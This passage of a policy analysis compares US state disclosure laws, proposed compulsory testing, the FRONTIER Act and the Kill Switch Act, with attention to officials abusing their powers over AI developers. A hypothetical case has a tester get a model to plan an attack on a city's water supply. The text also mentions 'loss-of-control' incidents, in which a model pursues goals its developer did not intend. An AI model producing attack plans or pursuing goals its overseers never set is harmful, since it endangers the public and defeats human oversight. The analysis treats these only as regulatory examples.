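### Disclosure, audits and compulsory testing

The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, and fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

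These laws give officials little leverage because none of the reporting or audit duties requires an official to approve a release. A $1 million fine would equal a little over an hour of lost income for the developer in the worked example, which lost $20 million a day. An independent audit could also help a company answer a false accusation. State officials still have some discretion, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) stresses that much depends on how California carries out its law. A hostile attorney general could find fault with one company's framework and accept a similar one from another.

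But disclosure may not stop a dangerous release, so some lawmakers want compulsory testing. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed that the Energy Department test the most powerful models before their developers can sell them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program as mandatory above a set level of computing power. The argument for compulsory testing despite the risk of abuse is that an attack with an untested model could do far more harm than an unfair delay, and a court could not undo the attack. Mowshowitz likewise accepts a power to block models despite that risk.

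That argument is strong for testing but weaker for an open-ended power to withhold approval. Congress could require every developer above the threshold to hand over its model for testing, and let the release go ahead on a fixed date unless an official issues an order blocking it and gives reasons. Without such a date, a tester could punish a company by working slowly.

| Design | What officials could stop | Time limit | When a court could step in |
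|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 framework | Nothing formally, though they can ask | 30 days on paper | Unclear, since there may be no order |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | After a final order |
| Kill Switch Act | Use of a model after an incident | None | At once, in the D.C. Circuit |
| State disclosure and audit laws | No release through their reporting and audit duties | Not applicable | When a state seeks a penalty |

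### A hypothetical case under the two bills

Suppose a developer has sued the administration and is selling a new model that earns $20 million a day. An outside tester reports a way to get the model to plan an attack on a city's water supply. Nobody yet knows whether the plan would work. The secretary dislikes the company and is also worried about the water supply.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop sales immediately and without notice by stating in writing that there was no time to give notice.

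| Day | Event | Income lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order | None |
| 1 | The developer asks for a hearing | $20 million |
| 31 | The secretary's time to decide runs out | $620 million |
| 38 | The order lapses if there is no final order | $760 million |
| 48 | A judge rules, if the secretary issued a final order on day 31, the developer sued that day and the court took 17 days, as Lin did | $960 million |
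| 121 | The final order lapses or the secretary renews it | $2.42 billion |

If the plan would have worked, this is a good result, because the model was off the market before anyone could use it. The order would also have to describe any fix that could end the danger, so the developer might return the model to the market within days. If the plan was nonsense, the secretary could still wait until day 38 and let the order lapse. By then the developer would have lost $760 million, the public might never have seen the reasons for the order, and no judge would have ruled on them.

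Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could not act yet, because the law applies only after an incident, and what happens in structured testing does not count as one. The model would stay on sale whether it was harmless or dangerous, and a dangerous one might stay on sale until it had contributed to ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

But the bill would protect the company less than it appears to. It also counts as an incident a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If a hospital reported that the model had once ignored an instruction, an official could call that a loss of control and order a shutdown with no end date. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a court could enforce that requirement, but perhaps not quickly. The Commerce Department could also send an export-control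 letter without waiting for an incident, because the bill leaves every other power in place.

### Whether a statute would lower the risk

The Cato Institute thinks any vetting agency is likely to become political, and that officials could order extra reviews of a disfavored company's product, as they could with a drug. Yet it calls the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because a drug regulator must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. It wants Congress to pass a narrow law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do. Conner, who shares few of Cato's politics, also wants Congress to set the rules. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the arguments about officials' motives in June matter less than the fact that the government had abruptly created a licensing system in practice.

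Others fear that a formal power would make abuse more effective. At present, a developer can refuse a request and force officials to find a legal basis, which may be doubtful. Under the FRONTIER Act, the legal basis would be clear. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. A careful official who wanted to punish a company would probably prefer that power to a disputed reading of the export rules.

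The two Anthropic rulings are the best available test of whether statutory limits restrain officials. The limits did not stop Hegseth, who skipped steps that Congress had required. They helped afterward in California, where Lin could set the designation aside for breaches of procedure regardless of Hegseth's motive. In Washington, however, Katsas excused the late notice as harmless. Procedural rules therefore protect a company much better if the statute makes any order that breaks them invalid.

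A new law would be most likely to reduce abuse if it replaced the powers officials already have. The FRONTIER Act replaces some of them, at least for the gravest dangers, while the Kill Switch Act only adds a power. A law that left export controls and informal requests untouched could make abuse more likely, since officials could choose whichever route had the fewest safeguards.

Passing a law that takes powers away from a president is difficult because the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that a president would probably veto any attempt to reduce the power of federal agencies. After the midterm elections, Londoño wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation but the administration prefers a light touch,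 so he hopes for a modest law that both can accept. Such a compromise might spare companies new duties while placing no limits on officials.
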